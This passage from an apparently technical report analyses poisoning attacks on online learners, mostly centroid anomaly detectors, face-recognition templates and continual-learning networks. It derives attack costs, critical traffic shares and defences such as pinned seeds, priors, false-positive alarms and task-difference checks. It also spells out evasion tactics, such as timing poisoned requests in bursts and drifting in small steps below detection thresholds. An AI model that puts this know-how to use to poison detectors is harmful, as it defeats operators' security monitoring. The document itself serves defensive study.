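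An attacker can benefit before the poisoning is complete. Under the finite window, the system initially accepted an attacker's real face about 1% of the time. After five poisoned images, the rate rose to between 10% and 20%, while the victim could still log in almost as often as before. After ten, it was close to 50% for most victims, but by then the system was also rejecting many of the victims, who might have noticed. Full memory slowed this early rise but didn't prevent it.

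No genuine images arrived during the attack in these trials. The seeds were also tiny, so the small counts are better evidence about systems that store ten images than about forgetting in general. The ratio between the two rules is more useful.

### Pinning the seed in the window

An operator could try to get the benefits of both designs by pinning the seed, that is, keeping some clean points in the window permanently and replacing only the rest with new data. For a centroid detector, this caps how far an attacker can move the centre.

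Let ρ be the fraction of the window that is pinned, and measure distances in radii from the mean of the pinned points, which is also where the centre starts. Suppose that the centre has never moved further than L. Every poisoned point in the window then lies at most L + 1 from the start, because the detector only admitted points within one radius of its centre. Even if poison fills all the replaceable places, the pinned points still contribute zero to the mean, so the centre is at most (1 − ρ)(L + 1) from the start. If this is no greater than L, the centre can't get past L. The smallest value for which that holds is

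L = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

Pinning half the window therefore limits the attacker to one radius, and pinning a quarter limits them to three. This holds whichever rule the detector uses to replace the other points, and however many the attacker sends. A full-memory learner offers no such guarantee. It never deletes its seed, but the seed's share of the data shrinks towards zero as more points arrive, whereas the pinned share stays at ρ. (A limit of the same form applies when honest data make up a steady part of what arrives.)

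Below the limit, pinning raises the attack cost by a moderate amount. If the detector uses the averaging rule for its replaceable points, the cost is

M = −nL ln(1 − d/L), for d less than L.

With half of a 1,000-point window pinned, the attacker needs 693 points to move the centre half a radius, compared with 500 without pinning. A full-memory learner that started with 1,000 clean points, twice the number pinned here, can be moved the same distance with 649. With the pinned window, moving the centre 0.9 radii takes about 2,300 points, and no number of points will move it a full radius.

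For nearby targets, the operator has to pin nearly the whole window. To keep the centre from moving d radii, the operator must pin at least 1/(1 + d) of the window, which is 85% for the farthest of the 20 exploits and 95% for the nearest. In a window of 1,000, that leaves only about 150 or 55 places for new data. The pinned points would also limit the centre's response to honest drift as much as they limit its response to the attack.

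Face ID resembles this design because the phone keeps the measurements from enrolment while later ones expire. Apple doesn't disclose how the phone combines the two, so the formula can't give a limit for Face ID.

The limit also depends on the detector comparing new points with a mean. One of the classifiers that Lovisotto and colleagues attacked instead compares each new face with the closest stored sample. Pinned samples don't slow an attack on such a system. The attacker adds a sample one radius from an honest one, then another a radius beyond that, and so on. An attacker who can place samples exactly needs three of them to reach a target three radii outside the original boundary, however many samples the seed contains.

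## What changes when honest data keep arriving?

The formulas so far assume that the attacker supplies every point that arrives after the seed. Most detectors also go on receiving honest data, which pull the centre back towards its starting position. For a finite-window learner, Kloft and Laskov proved that this puts a ceiling on the attack. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the incoming points, the average displacement stays below

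ν/(1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack goes on. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre about 0.053 radii. One who sends 20% can move it 0.25 radii, and one who sends half can move it a full radius.

### Where the pull matches the push

In this model, each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ν. Otherwise it is honest, and honest points have their mean at the original centre. The detector uses the averaging rule with a window of n points, and for now it accepts every honest point.

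An ideally placed poisoned point still moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, wherever the centre happens to be. An honest point lies, on average, d radii behind the centre, so it moves the centre back by d/n. When the attack begins, d is zero and the honest points offer no resistance, but their pull grows as the centre moves. The expected change per arriving point is

(ν − (1 − ν)d)/n,

which falls to zero when d reaches ν/(1 − ν).

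Each arrival closes a fraction (1 − ν)/n of the remaining gap between the centre and the ceiling. After i arrivals, honest and poisoned together, the fraction of the gap still open is

a = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i,

and the expected displacement is (1 − a)ν/(1 − ν).

The limit on how far an attacker can move the centre, measured in radii, equals the number of poisoned points that arrive for each honest one. To move it 0.1 radii, the attacker must send more than one poisoned point for every ten honest ones.

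A window with pinned points has a limit of the same form, with the pinned fraction replacing the honest share, 1 − ν. The formula for the attacker's cost, M = −nL ln(1 − d/L), also applies here, with L = ν/(1 − ν).

On average, a detector whose traffic is 90% honest is as well protected as one with 90% of its window pinned. It can also follow drift, because the new honest points reflect current behaviour.

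### What a larger window changes

The ceiling does not depend on the window size n, so a larger window slows the attack without lowering the displacement it eventually reaches. Suppose an attacker with 20% of the traffic wants to move the centre 0.2 radii, where the ceiling is 0.25 radii. This takes about 400 poisoned points among 2,000 arrivals with a window of 1,000, and about 4,000 among 20,000 with a window of 10,000.

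Kloft and Laskov tested the formula by simulation, with an attacker's share of 5%, a window of 100,000 and honest points spread uniformly over a circle. Each run lasted 500,000 arrivals, long enough for the centre to reach 99% of its ceiling according to the formula. The average of ten runs closely followed the predicted curve.

However, the ceiling applies only to the average displacement. In any one run, the centre fluctuates because the order of honest and poisoned points is random and the honest points vary. An attacker needs the detector to accept the target only once, so they can wait for a fluctuation that carries the centre past the ceiling.

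A larger window does help here, because each point then moves the centre less. If honest points are spread evenly over a disc and the attacker supplies 5% of all points, the standard deviation of the displacement is about 0.012 radii with a window of 1,000 points, nearly a quarter of the ceiling, and about 0.0012 radii with a window of 100,000. An operator with a small window should therefore leave some margin between the ceiling and the nearest target.

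### Attackers who send their points in bursts

The formula also assumes that the attacker's share is constant, but an attacker can choose when to send. The Fraunhofer institute received about ten web requests a minute. If its detector had a window of 1,000, an attacker who sent 60 poisoned requests in one minute would move the centre almost 0.06 radii, because only about ten honest requests would arrive to pull it back. That is enough to reach the nearest of the 20 exploits, at 0.058 radii. The 60 requests are 0.4% of the day's traffic, whereas an attacker with a constant share would need more than 5%.

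The relevant figure is the attacker's share of traffic over roughly the time the window takes to turn over. At the institute's rate of traffic, a window of 1,000 turns over in less than two hours, and quiet periods at night would help the attacker. A window of 100,000 takes about a week. To reach the same exploit within a day, the attacker would have to send about 6,200 requests, or 30% of that day's traffic.

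An operator could also store incoming requests for a day and train on a random sample of them. The whole day's honest traffic would then dilute a one-minute burst.

A constant share of poisoned data is easier to justify when the data come from many people who can each contribute only a little. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which develops guarantees against attackers who adapt to the model as it learns, uses the same mixture of honest and poisoned points. Its example is a system that learns from the feedback of many users, a small fraction of whom are hostile. If each user can give only one rating a day, a few hostile users can't supply most of the data, even for an hour.

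### A full-memory learner with honest arrivals

Kloft and Laskov give the ceiling only for the finite window. The extension below to full memory is this report's own derivation, under their assumptions that the detector always accepts honest points and that these points are centred on the old mean.

Suppose the learner has S points stored. The next arrival changes the displacement by (ν − (1 − ν)d)/S on average, so the ceiling is again ν/(1 − ν). Each arrival closes a fraction (1 − ν)/S of the remaining gap, while the training set grows by a fraction 1/S. Every 1% of growth therefore closes about (1 − ν)% of the gap. Adding up these small changes, growth from N points to S points reduces the gap to

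(N/S)^(1 − ν)

of its original size. At displacement d, the part of the gap still open is 1 − d(1 − ν)/ν. Setting the two equal gives the factor by which the total data must grow:

S/N = (1 − d(1 − ν)/ν)^(−1/(1 − ν)).

The attacker supplies a fraction ν of the new points, so

M = νN[(1 − d(1 − ν)/ν)^(−1/(1 − ν)) − 1], for d less than ν/(1 − ν).

If the seed has 1,000 points and the attacker supplies half of the new ones, the total number of points must quadruple for the attacker to achieve a displacement of half a radius. This takes 3,000 new points, 1,500 of them from the attacker. An attacker who supplies all the new points needs only 649.

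As ν approaches 1, the growth factor approaches e^d and the formula approaches the earlier bound, N(e^d − 1). At ν = 0.99, the formula gives 653 points for half a radius.

The table shows the average number of poisoned points needed to move the centre by a tenth of a radius. The seed size is 1,000, and the finite-window learner uses a window of the same size.

| Attacker's share ν | Ceiling in radii | Finite window | Full memory |
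|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 100 | 105 |
| 50% | 1 | 105 | 117 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 128 | 179 |
| 12% | 0.136 | 180 | 419 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 256 | 1,192 |
| 5% | 0.053 | impossible | impossible |

Full memory adds only 5% to the cost of reaching such a close target when the attacker supplies all the incoming points, but multiplies it by almost five when the attacker supplies 10% of them. The honest points that arrive during the attack stay in the training set, so the centre becomes harder to move just as the pull back towards the original mean gets stronger.

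The size of the seed still matters for targets below the ceiling, where doubling N doubles the number of poisoned points the attacker needs. It does not change the ceiling. Even with a small seed, the attacker cannot on average reach a target beyond the ceiling, and no seed is large enough to permanently prevent the attacker from reaching a target below it.

### When the detector rejects honest points

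In practice the detector does not accept every honest point. As the centre moves towards the target, honest points on the far side fall outside the sphere, so the detector rejects them. These points would have pulled the centre back hardest. Without them, the attacker's share of the admitted data rises and the centre moves further, which excludes more honest points.

If the centre moves more than one radius, the sphere no longer covers the original mean. If it moves more than two, the detector accepts no honest points and the attacker has full control. The simple ceiling is therefore unreliable for attackers who supply more than half the data, because it counts as accepted some honest points that the detector would reject.

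Kloft and Laskov deal with this by adding an alarm on false positives, meaning honest points that the detector wrongly rejects. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α. If the rate rises above α, the learner stops updating and returns to its seeded state. Under this rule, the expected displacement is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

This is the first ceiling with the honest share reduced from 1 − ν to (1 − ν)(1 − α), so honest points that the detector may reject count as the attacker's. With α at 0.5%, the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii for an attacker with 5% of the traffic, and from 0.176 to 0.182 for one with 15%. The alarm keeps rejected honest points from raising the ceiling much, but it doesn't bring the ceiling below its original value.

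The proof also requires the honest data to be symmetric about the original centre along the direction of the attack. Otherwise, returning to the seeded state could help the attacker.

The 2012 paper's formal definition of the alarm reverses the condition for updating. A learner implemented as printed would reset when it rejected too few honest points. The explanation in the text is correct.

### Choosing the alarm's threshold

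The threshold must be high enough not to keep switching off the updates, but low enough to catch an attack. Kloft and Laskov set the detector's radius so that it should reject about 0.1% of honest requests. They then attacked it with different shares of poisoned traffic and measured the false-positive rate after every step on 500 held-out honest requests. They chose a threshold of 0.5% based on the highest rate in ten runs for each share.

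On 500 requests, however, a threshold of 0.5% falls between two rejections and three, so one more rejection can trigger the alarm. A steadier alarm would need a larger held-out set. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the rate with confidence, and only then training on them.

The held-out requests serve here as a trusted reference set. They are more useful than a count of rejections in live traffic, because the operator can't tell from that count how many of the rejected requests were honest. An attacker could also send thousands of obviously strange requests to trigger the alarm and stop the detector from learning. Rejected requests don't move the detector's centre, so they don't affect the results on the held-out set.

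The alarm can also stop some attacks that the ceiling doesn't limit. Even an attacker who supplies all the incoming data can't move the centre several radii unnoticed, because the detector would then reject the entire held-out set. The alarm is much less useful against nearby targets. If the honest points all lie within 0.8 radii of the mean, for example, the centre can move 0.2 radii before the detector rejects any of them, and all 20 exploits are closer than that.

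### The share needed for real exploits

A target that requires a displacement of d has a critical share of

ν = d/(1 + d),

below which the attack fails on average. Kloft and Laskov calculated this for the 20 exploits. Their distances from the boundary, 0.058 to 0.179 radii, give critical shares of about 5.5% to 15.2%. Five of them had critical shares below 10%, and the other 15 were between 13.2% and 15.2%. The text of the 2012 paper gives the range as "5 to 20 percent", but its own table agrees with the 5–15% that Kloft and Laskov had reported in their shorter paper.

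They then simulated attacks on a detector with the averaging rule. For the most distant exploit, on the IIS 5.0 web server, the predicted threshold was 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed when the attacker controlled 5%, 10% or 14%, and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest exploit, on WebAdmin, the predicted threshold was 5.5%. That attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

The formula did well in both cases, although these were the only two exploits simulated this way. The simulated poison must also have been close to ideal. In the earlier test with requests assembled from real text, the centre moved at about half the ideal speed. If each poisoned point moved the centre only half as far, the critical shares would rise to about 10% for the nearest exploit and 26% for the farthest, and the attack at 16% would have failed.

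Two errors in the 2012 paper could mislead readers. The condition for the attack to fail is printed as a target distance from the centre of less than ν/(1 − ν). It should be a required displacement, measured from the edge of the sphere, of more than ν/(1 − ν). The share at which the WebAdmin attack failed is printed as "0.45" but should be 0.045, as the accompanying graph shows. With 45% of the traffic, the attacker would have had about eight times the critical share.

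Kloft and Laskov argue that needing such a large share could make an attack on a highly visible site prohibitively expensive. The number of poisoned requests needed depends on the volume of honest traffic. If a site receives 100 million honest requests a day, an attacker would have to keep sending between about 6 million and 18 million poisoned ones a day. At the institute where Kloft and Laskov collected their data, the attacker would need only about 840 to 2,600 a day. Even the higher figure is less than two requests a minute, which one computer could easily send.

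### The same balance in other learners

A similar ceiling appears in learners that adjust a model a little after each batch of data. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied attackers who change the labels on some of the incoming examples. Their learner first trains on clean data until it has settled, and only then does the attack begin. What restrains the attacker is a cost, C, that makes larger changes to the labels more expensive. For a simple linear model trained on large batches, of which the attacker can alter a fraction ν, the learner ends up on average

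ν/(ν + C)

of the way from the correct model to the one the attacker wants. With C equal to 1, an attacker who can alter 10% of each batch moves the learner about 9% of the way, and one who can alter half moves it a third of the way.

The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the model, so it corresponds to 1/n. Neither the learning rate nor the amount of clean training before the attack appears in this result. Simulations with artificial data matched the formula, and a classifier of handwritten digits showed the same general pattern. But the formula may understate the danger, because it describes an attacker who does not account for the clean examples in each batch. An attacker who knew about them could make larger changes to compensate.

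*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives the minimum share of poisoned data an attacker needs when a learner trains on a fixed mixture of clean and poisoned data. For training to settle on the model the attacker wants, the clean and poisoned points must pull on that model equally hard in opposite directions. If each poisoned point can pull only so hard, the attacker needs a minimum number of them for each clean point. In the centroid detector, an honest point pulls with an average strength of d and a poisoned point with at most 1, so the attacker again needs at least d poisoned points for each honest one.

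Logistic regression, a common classification method, has such a limit for many of the models an attacker might choose. Lu and colleagues show that least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, has no such limit if the attacker can use arbitrarily extreme values, so any share of poisoned data above zero is enough. A centroid detector with no admission rule has the same weakness.

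## What does a large seed cost in accuracy and adaptivity?

A large seed slows honest learning as well as attacks. When the data that a full-memory learner is meant to model shift to a new mean, m new honest points move its centre only

m/(N + m)

of the way there. It takes N points to cover half the distance and 9N to cover 90% of it. A finite-window learner with the averaging rule covers 90% after about 2.3n points, however long it has been running.

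### How long an honest change takes to register

The fraction m/(N + m) is the new points' share of the training set if the change is small enough for the detector to accept them all. With the averaging rule, each new point instead closes 1/n of the remaining gap, so about e^(−m/n) of the original gap is left after m points. A detector that drops its oldest point adapts faster still, closing 90% of the gap after 0.9n points and all of it after n.

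At the Fraunhofer institute's 14,500 web requests a day, a detector with a window of 1,000 requests would make 90% of its adjustment to a change in less than four hours. With a seed of 167,000, the size at which the WebAdmin exploit requires 10,000 poisoned requests, a full-memory detector would need 1.5 million new requests to adjust as much. Those would take more than three months to arrive. The delay also grows with the detector's age. After a year it would hold almost 5.5 million requests, and the same adjustment would take more than nine years.

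Honest data move the centre more slowly than an attacker can. The attacker can place every poisoned point a full radius ahead of the centre, whereas honest points stay around their new mean and pull the centre less as it approaches that mean. If the seed has 1,000 points and the honest mean shifts by one radius, moving the centre half a radius takes 1,000 honest points but only 649 poisoned ones. Doubling the seed doubles both numbers, so it doesn't make honest data any faster relative to the attacker.

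Barreno and colleagues make the general point that the more a learner relies on prior knowledge, the less influence both attackers and legitimate data have on it.

### When the detector locks itself out

The admission rule can permanently prevent the detector from adapting, rather than just delay it. If honest data suddenly move by more than one radius, the new points fall outside the sphere, so the detector flags them and keeps them out of the training set. The centre therefore doesn't move, and the detector continues to reject honest points no matter how long it runs or how small the seed is. An attacker could still move the same centre several radii by advancing in small steps.

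Gradual honest drift can cause the same deadlock. Suppose the honest mean moves v radii with each arriving point. Under the averaging rule, each point closes 1/n of the gap between the centre and the honest mean, so the gap settles at nv radii, where each correction equals the drift. If the mean moves one radius every 2,000 points, a window of 1,000 trails by half a radius and keeps up. A window of 10,000 would have to trail by five radii, but the detector stops accepting honest points once the gap exceeds one radius.

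A full-memory detector can't follow steady drift for long, whatever the size of its seed. With a very large seed, the centre hardly moves, and the detector deadlocks after about one radius of drift. With a tiny seed, the centre is the average of all the data along the path, about halfway between the start and the current data, so the detector deadlocks after about two radii.

These figures assume that honest points lie close to their mean. Real data are more spread out, so a few points on the near side of the new cluster may still fall inside the sphere. These points pull the centre toward the new cluster, so the detector may slowly recover, but until then it raises false alarms on most honest traffic.

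Kloft and Laskov's false-positive alarm makes the problem worse if the operator never refreshes the held-out requests. A detector that follows a large honest change will start rejecting the old requests, which triggers the alarm and returns the detector to its seed. To fix either problem, someone has to collect new data and confirm that they are honest, while the detector is flagging almost everything as suspicious.

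### How much old data to keep

Without drift, more data improve the estimate, with diminishing returns. If the root-mean-square distance of honest points from their mean is about half a radius, the mean of 1,000 points is typically off by 0.016 radii and the mean of 100,000 by 0.0016. The first is already accurate enough for most purposes, so the other 99,000 points mainly add resistance to poisoning.

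When the correct answers drift, old data also introduce error. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) studied classification when the correct answers change slowly, and asked how long a learner can go without new examples before it loses track of them. Their algorithm ignores all but the most recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of those.

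To reach an error rate of ε, the algorithm needs about (V/ε) log(1/ε) recent examples, up to a constant factor. V is the VC-dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines in a plane. The algorithm tolerates a drift of about ε²/(V ln(1/ε)) per example, where drift is the chance that the correct answer to a random question changes from one example to the next. Halving the acceptable error rate therefore requires a little more than twice as many examples and cuts the tolerable drift to less than a quarter. For two common families of classifiers, Helmbold and Long proved that no algorithm can tolerate drift above a constant times ε²/V, however much computing power it has.

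In that model the questions come from a fixed source and only the answers change. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the source of the examples change too. The bound on the error rate first falls in proportion to V/t after t examples, as it would without drift. It then levels off, however many more examples are collected, at a value that rises with the square root of the drift rate.

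Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the trade-off in a simple form for the general case, in which the labels may be noisy. If the distribution changes by at most Δ per example, training on the last n examples gives an error, beyond that of the best available classifier, of about

√(V/n) + nΔ.

The first term is the sampling error, which falls as the window grows, and the second is the error from stale data, which rises. Up to constants, their sum is smallest at a window of (V/Δ²)^(1/3), where the error is about (VΔ)^(1/3). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* supports the cube root by showing that the tolerable drift for a given error ε is about ε³/V, up to a logarithmic factor.

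If drift doubles, the best window shrinks by 37% and the error rises by 26%. Halving the error requires drift eight times slower and a window four times as long. Seed data are the oldest data a learner has, so they are the first to fall outside the best window.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which every small change goes in the same direction. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for models trained on a sequence of tasks, how much past data to keep depends on the kind of drift. If the correct solutions stay within a bounded region, the learner should keep all of it. If they move steadily in one direction, it should train on the current task only. If they move at random, a window of intermediate length is best.

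Their experiments compared a network trained on all data so far with one that started from scratch on each task. On photographs of ten kinds of object taken from 2004 to 2014, which changed gradually, the first network averaged 68.1% accuracy and the second 46.5%. Starting from scratch did better on five unrelated image collections, averaging 47.0% accuracy against 43.0%, and on ten robot tasks, with a success rate of 51.4% against 27.4%, although the robot results varied widely between runs.

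The large gain on the photographs came mostly from not having to relearn. When the researchers quadrupled the training per period, the gap in average accuracy shrank from about 22 points to 9, and by the end of each period the two networks were equally accurate. A seed might likewise improve accuracy mainly by providing a good starting point.

*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested an anomaly detector with windows of 100 to 2,000 points. Before a drift, the different windows performed about equally well because the researchers had trained the model in advance. After the drift, the model with a window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the one with 100 but ended up more accurate. The researchers settled on a group of models with windows between 1,000 and 3,000.

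### Adding the attacker to the choice of window

Suppose the operator also wants a minimum attack cost. Honest points lie half a radius from their mean, as before, and the mean drifts by one radius every 250,000 points. The detector uses the averaging rule, and the operator wants to keep out a target 0.1 radii beyond the edge of a sphere centred on the current honest mean.

With the averaging rule, the sampling error of the centre is 0.5/√(2n) and its lag is n/250,000. Their sum is smallest at n = 1,250, where the sampling error is 0.01 and the lag is 0.005. An attacker who supplies all the incoming points would need only 125 to reach the target.

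A longer window seems to solve this, since the attack cost is nd. But the lag can work in the attacker's favour. If the honest data have been moving away from the target, the centre trails behind on the target's side, and the attacker has only d − nv radii left to cover. The cost is then

M = n(d − nv).

| Window n | Sampling error | Lag | Total error | M, ignoring lag | M, when data drift away from the target |
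|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 125 | 119 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 500 | 400 |
| 12,500 | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 2,000 | 400 |

The number of points the attacker must send, shown in the last column, peaks at n = d/(2v), where it equals d²/(4v), or 625 points in this example. An operator who wants to require 400 points should choose a window of 5,000, because a window of 20,000 gives the same protection with more than three times the error. An operator who wants to require 1,000 needs another defence, such as a smaller radius or a limit on how much any one source can send.

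This peak occurs only for targets that the data are drifting away from, such as an attack that resembles last month's traffic. For a target in the direction of the drift, the lag increases the distance the attacker must cover. The operator seldom knows which kind of target the attacker will choose.

The example also assumes that the operator knows the drift rate. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need to know it. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window as long as the latest n examples and the latest 2n differ by no more than chance would explain. When they differ by more, it stops and trains on the latest n. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee achievable when the drift is known in advance. The algorithm never estimates the drift, which is impossible when each distribution supplies only one example, as *An Improved Algorithm for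 Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) also notes.

However, the algorithm cannot detect an attacker. If the latest 500 points are all poisoned and the 500 before them are clean, the algorithm may discard the clean ones as out of date because the two sets differ. A seed offers no protection here, because the attacker can make the learner stop using it.

Separate drift detectors have a similar weakness. Most compare an earlier stretch of data with a later one, and Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift detected depends on where the data is split. In their example, a mean rises gradually from 0 to 10. A detector that splits the record in half compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, neither of which describes the data at the beginning or the end. Operators also rarely know when real changes happened, so they can't check whether an alarm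 was right. On 11 data streams, ordinary methods that ignored drift often did better than those with detectors.

### A prior is a seed made of imaginary data

An operator can get the effect of a seed without collecting one. Suppose the operator has an initial guess, c₀, for the centre and penalises the learner for leaving it. Given m data points x₁ to x_m, the learner chooses the centre c that minimises

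Σ(xᵢ − c)² + k(c − c₀)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = (kc₀ + Σxᵢ)/(k + m).

This is the ordinary mean of the m real points and k imaginary points at c₀. The earlier formulas for the attack cost and the delay after an honest change apply with k in place of N.

The same formula comes out of Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses what the operator believes before seeing any data. If the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the operator's uncertainty about the mean is a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the best estimate is the one above with

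k = σ²/τ².

If σ is 0.5 radii, an operator who is confident of the mean to within 0.05 radii has a prior equivalent to 100 data points. The same rule applies to a real seed of N points. Its mean has an uncertainty of σ/√N, and substituting that for τ gives k = N.

The SpamBayes filter has a prior of this kind. Nelson describes each word's score as having a beta prior, which works like a number of imaginary messages containing the word, some of them spam.

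Imaginary points don't have to be collected, so an operator can set k as high as they like. But a real seed of a million points makes the centre accurate as well as hard to move. A large k makes the centre just as hard to move even if c₀ is a poor guess, and the learner then needs a lot of honest data to correct it.

It also matters which model the penalty refers to. If the learner trains on a window of n recent points and always pays a penalty for leaving the initial centre, the k imaginary points never expire. They act like a pinned seed, and neither an attacker nor honest drift can move the centre more than n/k radii by small steps. If the penalty is for leaving the previous centre, the reference point moves with every update. One new point then gives

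c′ = (kc + x)/(k + 1),

which is the fading-weight rule with a window of k + 1. The initial model therefore loses its influence over time.

### Networks trained on one task after another

Many neural networks learn in this second way. In continual learning, a network trains on a series of tasks, often without access to the data from earlier ones. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what the network learned from earlier ones. One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour.

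Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse poisoning for a broad class of such methods. At task t, the new weights w_t are those that minimise

(average loss on task t) + ½‖w − w_(t−1)‖²,

where the distance in the second term uses a matrix, H_t, that makes changes to some weights more expensive than others. Choosing H_t is the defender's only means of control.

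For linear regression, one standard choice builds H_t from the input data of all earlier tasks. Training with the penalty then gives exactly the same answer as retraining on all the data so far with a small prior, without having to store that data.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each change is, and whether it shifts the average of the data or only adds noise. A change counts as bounded if its permitted size grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

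| Poisoned tasks | Size of change | Effect on the data | Can the learner still converge on the correct model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction | Bounded | Shifts the average | No guarantee |
| A constant fraction | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Yes, with a check between tasks |
| A constant fraction | Bounded | Noise only | Yes, and faster with an adjusted penalty |

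The proof for the first row needs only a single weight. Let b be its initial error, and suppose the attacker shifts the data in every task by s. At each task the learner keeps a fraction of its old value and takes the rest from the new data. Write P for the product of all the fractions it has kept, which is the influence that the initial value still has. The expected error at the end is

Pb + (1 − P)s.

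Even when nobody is attacking, the learner can correct its initial error only if the penalty P falls to zero. But then the starting point no longer affects the learner, and an attacker can make it end up wrong by s.

The result only rules out an error of zero, and a learner with a good clean seed can still be accurate. With b = 0.1, s = 1 and P = 0.9, the final error is 0.19. But the learner would also follow only a tenth of an honest change of the same size. Hu and Duan call this an identifiability crisis, because a steady malicious shift is statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate one.

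If the attacker poisons a random fraction ν of the tasks rather than all of them, s becomes νs in the formula, so the unpoisoned tasks reduce the damage but don't remove it.

Noise is easier to deal with because it averages out over many tasks, unless its variance grows as fast as the number of tasks. An attacker with a limited budget does best by concentrating the noise on the features the model is most sensitive to. Hu and Duan's defence for the last row adjusts the penalty to make the model less sensitive to those features.

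### Comparing consecutive tasks

For the third row, Hu and Duan devised a check for an abrupt difference between one task and the next. The size of the latest update doesn't reliably show whether a task is poisoned, because a large update may also come from a clean task correcting damage from an earlier attack.

Their score combines the last two updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. With a single weight that keeps 90% of its old value at each task, the score is proportional to

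(latest update) − 0.9 × (previous update).

Suppose the correct value is 0 but earlier poisoning has left the model at 1. Two honest tasks move it by −0.1 and then by −0.09. The score for the second update is −0.09 + 0.09 = 0, so the check does not flag it as the model recovers. If the second task is instead poisoned and has the value 1, the update is smaller, at 0.01, but the score rises to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1.

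When the score is well above its recent average, the system discards the last two updates, because either of the two tasks could be the poisoned one. Hu and Duan prove that, for linear regression in which the attacker changes only the labels, a version of this check with a calculated threshold keeps the error below a constant times K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. If the number of poisoned tasks doubles, the total must therefore quadruple to keep the same bound.

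The check detected every attack in tests on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks with ten poisoned at random. On CIFAR-100, the defended network's accuracy stayed close to an unattacked network's, while undefended networks learned more slowly. Accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the poisoning.

The CIFAR-100 network also held up better under attack than the CIFAR-10 network. Hu and Duan attribute this to its pretraining, because most of its weights were frozen and only the final layer learned from the tasks. Those frozen weights are similar to a pinned seed, but the two networks also differed in design and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the weights.

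The check tests for sudden differences, so an attacker who shifts the data a little further with each task could stay below the threshold. A lasting change also gets through, because after discarding two updates the system has nothing to compare the next task with and accepts it unchecked. Later tasks that resemble it then pass the check. This prevents the deadlock of the centroid detector, but the system accepts a persistent attacker's data as readily as an honest change.

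### What replaying old data restores

A single poisoned task can badly damage a network that keeps no old examples. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks with two kinds of object each. In the third task, they blurred every training image of one kind. This attack needs no access to the network or knowledge of the other tasks.

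The researchers trained a network on five tasks in sequence and blurred half the images it saw during the third. With a common method that tries to preserve a network's earlier outputs, final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the first two tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the last two. When they trained a network on all five tasks at once with the same blurred images, accuracy on the other four tasks didn't fall. The poisoned images were a tenth of the whole dataset in both cases.

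The attacker had to poison nearly all the images of the chosen kinds. In similar tests on CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of them was much less effective than blurring all. Poisoning the first task did by far the most harm to later learning. Pawlak and colleagues consider this less worrying because the operator has most control over the first task, which is the argument for a clean seed.

Increasing the penalty for change tenfold reduced the relative loss of accuracy on later tasks from 12.6% to 7.4%, but raised the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1% to 7.1%. The stronger penalty also preserves more of the earlier knowledge in the first place, so an attack has more to destroy.

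Keeping some old examples worked better for the tasks that weren't poisoned. The researchers gave a network a store of 2,000 examples to train on alongside each new task, and blurred all the images in the third task. Accuracy on the earlier and later tasks stayed within a percentage point of its normal level, but accuracy on the poisoned task fell from 74.8% to zero. With the method that preserves earlier outputs, which had no stored examples, the same attack had only reduced accuracy on that task from 50.2% to 39.9%.

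The network probably learned to identify the two new kinds of object by their blur, since all its other images were sharp. It then failed to recognise sharp pictures of them. Replaying seed data can preserve what the network learned from the seed, but it doesn't provide correct examples of anything the network has seen only in poisoned form.

The store was also guaranteed to be clean when the attack came, because the attacker could poison only one task. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic. An operator who fills the store from incoming data may later replay poison along with the clean examples. Filling it only from the seed avoids this but leaves nothing to replay from later tasks.

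Hu and Duan found that the value of replay depended on the attack. When they poisoned 10 of 100 tasks with a shift, a network that replayed clean examples did better than one that relied on a penalty. The replay network did significantly worse under frequent noise aimed at the most sensitive features, because it had no penalty to limit how far each poisoned task could move its weights.

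## Does the attacker's cost also grow with the seed for classifiers?

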